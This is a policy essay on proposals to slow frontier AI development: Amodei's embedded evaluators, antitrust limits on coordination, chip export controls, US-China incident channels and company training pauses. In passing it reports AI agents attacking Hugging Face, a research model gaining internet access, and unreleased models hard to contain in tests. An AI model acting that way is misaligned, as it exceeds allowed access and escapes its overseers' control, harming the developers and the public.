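But the restrictions delayed access to existing models, and a company that has to withdraw one model can keep training the next. The administration also acted with few rules and little transparency, so companies could not easily tell what would trigger a restriction.

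### Amodei's three steps

On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further than the July statement, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was his fear that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, which is his own judgement rather than a measured forecast.

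Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023. Models then were too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers from studying the models. Today's models can do such things, and he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster.

Amodei's first step is *embedded evaluators*. Each frontier company would give a team from an outside organisation, such as METR, continuing access like an employee's. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both how the company trains its models and the finished products. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Amodei wants governments to require it of the other frontier companies.

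Without embedded evaluators, nobody could trust a promise to slow down, though the evaluators would not slow anything down themselves. Amodei compares them with the supervisors who work inside some banks. Unlike a bank regulator, which can order a bank to change what it does, METR can only report what it finds. American supervisors worked inside the largest banks before the 2008 financial crisis and failed to prevent it.

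Evaluators may also be unable to share what they learn. Anthropic, for example, redacted key evidence from METR's October assessment. So an evaluator may be satisfied that a company is keeping its word but unable to convince a competitor, let alone the Chinese government.

The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Nothing yet binds companies to do this. Amodei notes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

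Antitrust law is the obvious difficulty, because an agreement between competitors to slow product development looks much like an agreement to restrict output. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers for conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls, and they settled by promising not to do so. That case involved a technology that protected the public, whereas Amodei wants to slow one that may endanger it. Few companies would want to be the test case for whether a court thinks that difference matters.

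Congress could change antitrust law, as it did for joint research in 1984. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular agreement.

The third step, global coordination, is also non-binding. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

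### Why he still wants to keep chips from China

Amodei's support for export controls can be compatible with a call for global coordination, because a country with a lead can slow down and still finish first. Suppose the leader needs *W* more months to reach a milestone and its rival needs *W* + *L*. If the rival keeps to its normal speed, the leader can spend up to *L* extra months on safety and still get there first.

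Dan Wang estimates the American lead at six to nine months, which is shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants. Anthropic's *2028* paper predicts a lead of 12 to 24 months under tight chip controls, which would be about long enough. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

The calculation is probably too pessimistic about a rival that learns mainly by copying, since that rival would have less to copy if the leader slowed down. Export controls also make diplomacy harder. China has less reason to join an agreement if the other members are trying to keep it behind, and chips are one of the few things the United States could offer in exchange for inspections.

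### Support from rivals, resistance in Washington

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, both agreed with Amodei that progress should slow down. It would be much harder to settle how much it should slow and who would check.

American politicians put more weight on the race. House Speaker Mike Johnson and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stressed staying ahead of China. In November, after a trip to China, Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

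That is a reasonable argument for having better models than an attacker, but a weaker one for building them as fast as possible. A lead helps only if the people defending hospitals and power grids can use the better models, and the government had restricted access to them for part of the summer.

### The September summit

Bessent also negotiated with China about AI safety. On September 20, in Manhattan, he proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out export controls on chips. China's commerce ministry later described the exchange as the countries' first dialogue on AI, held as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

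Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. He urged AI safeguards at the White House while President Trump resisted curbs, as The Business Times reported in *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments still agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

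Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House announced the United States and China would now call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, still called it AI when announcing the same agreement in *Urgent* (2026).

Neither government explained which incidents would be serious enough to report. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, hit an American company and hurt nobody, and OpenAI did not at first know that its own models were responsible. An American official might have seen no reason to tell Beijing, although a Chinese company could have been the next target.

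Chinese negotiators left such details for November because they had run out of time, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China–US AI dialogue will discuss"), a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster. It suggested that the two sides first define what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control, then agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen to a country that fails to report one. It also quoted Jerry McNerney, a Californian state senator, who thought his state could build trust with China sooner than the federal government.

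### What happened in November

On November 10 the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that officials had talked at a technical level but had nothing to announce, and called the talks "a work in progress", according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). Bessent sounded more hopeful. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he planned a dialogue in Shenzhen, where the two countries would share AI testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

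Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), which gives China's account of the meeting, does not mention this agreement, but it reports that Xi wanted AI always to remain under human control. As of November 28, neither side had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

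The agreement goes further than one from November 2024, in which Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it concerns how armies use AI, so it would not slow the companies that build it. On the day of the meeting, Trump also said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That week, his Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

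It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. On November 24, Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the China–US AI dialogue discuss next?") still described it as scheduled for that month. Abiri called the dialogue and the incident channel a good first step, but pointed out that the channel helps only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two countries to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

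Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. George Chen, a consultant, said that progress was easier on farm trade than on AI or chips, and that starting with farm trade could help build trust (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

Some people compare the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The two governments agreed on the hotline in June 1963, and less than two months later they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. So rivals can limit a dangerous technology while still competing. But the two governments kept testing underground, largely because they couldn't agree on inspections, and enforcing most limits on AI would also require inspections.

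### What companies did on their own

OpenAI paused training twice without waiting for an agreement. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). On September 20 it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access, and it resumed on October 1.

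OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it changed several procedures as a result. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

OpenAI's September pause is the best evidence that a frontier company can stop dangerous work while its competitors carry on. But OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to start again. The pause lasted only 11 days and probably delayed the company's research by no more than that. The better controls could save time later if they prevent a longer shutdown.

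Axios reported on November 24, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. According to the report, these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

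A company can still use a model for research without releasing it, so holding it back doesn't necessarily delay the next breakthrough. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Competitors also can't distil an unreleased model, so holding one back appeals to a company that wants to win the race as well as to a cautious one.

### Commerce, law and China

None of these events produced a limit on AI progress that outsiders could verify. Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators came closest, but it provides for inspection without limiting the pace of progress.

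For a company acting alone, commerce is the first obstacle. Suppose two developers normally progress at the same speed, and one is *L* months ahead. If the leader slows to a fraction *r* of its normal speed, the other catches up after

*L* / (1 − *r*) months

The table compares a Chinese competitor nine months behind with an American one that is, for the sake of the example, two months behind.

| Leader's speed | American competitor catches up after | Chinese competitor catches up after |
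|---|---|---|
| 90% of normal | 20 months | 90 months |
| 75% | 8 months | 36 months |
| 50% | 4 months | 18 months |
| Complete stop | 2 months | 9 months |

On these figures, an American company that slows down will lose its place to another American company long before it loses it to a Chinese one. OpenAI's 11-day pause would have used up about 4% of a nine-month lead over Chinese companies, but about 18% of a two-month lead over American ones. Competition between American companies would therefore discourage any of them from slowing down alone, even if China had no AI industry.

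An agreement between the American companies would remove most of that pressure. The law would then be the obstacle, though the companies could probably overcome it with Washington's help. The summer's restrictions suggest that the government could also impose a delay itself, at least on releases. But it has lacked the will to slow development, and Johnson and Bessent gave China as the reason.

So far the rivalry has had its effect mainly through American officials' fears of what China would do. Nobody has tested whether China would accept inspections, because the United States has not publicly proposed a limit. Xi's calls for human control of AI are encouraging, but they commit him to very little, and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in persuading the country ahead to slow down.

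The United States and China each have reason to prefer a different kind of limit, even if both sincerely want to slow down. If they agreed not to build models above a certain level of ability, China could catch up to that level and the American lead would disappear. If they instead agreed to limit how fast their models improve, the United States would stay ahead. A specific proposal would therefore reveal more about what each government wants.
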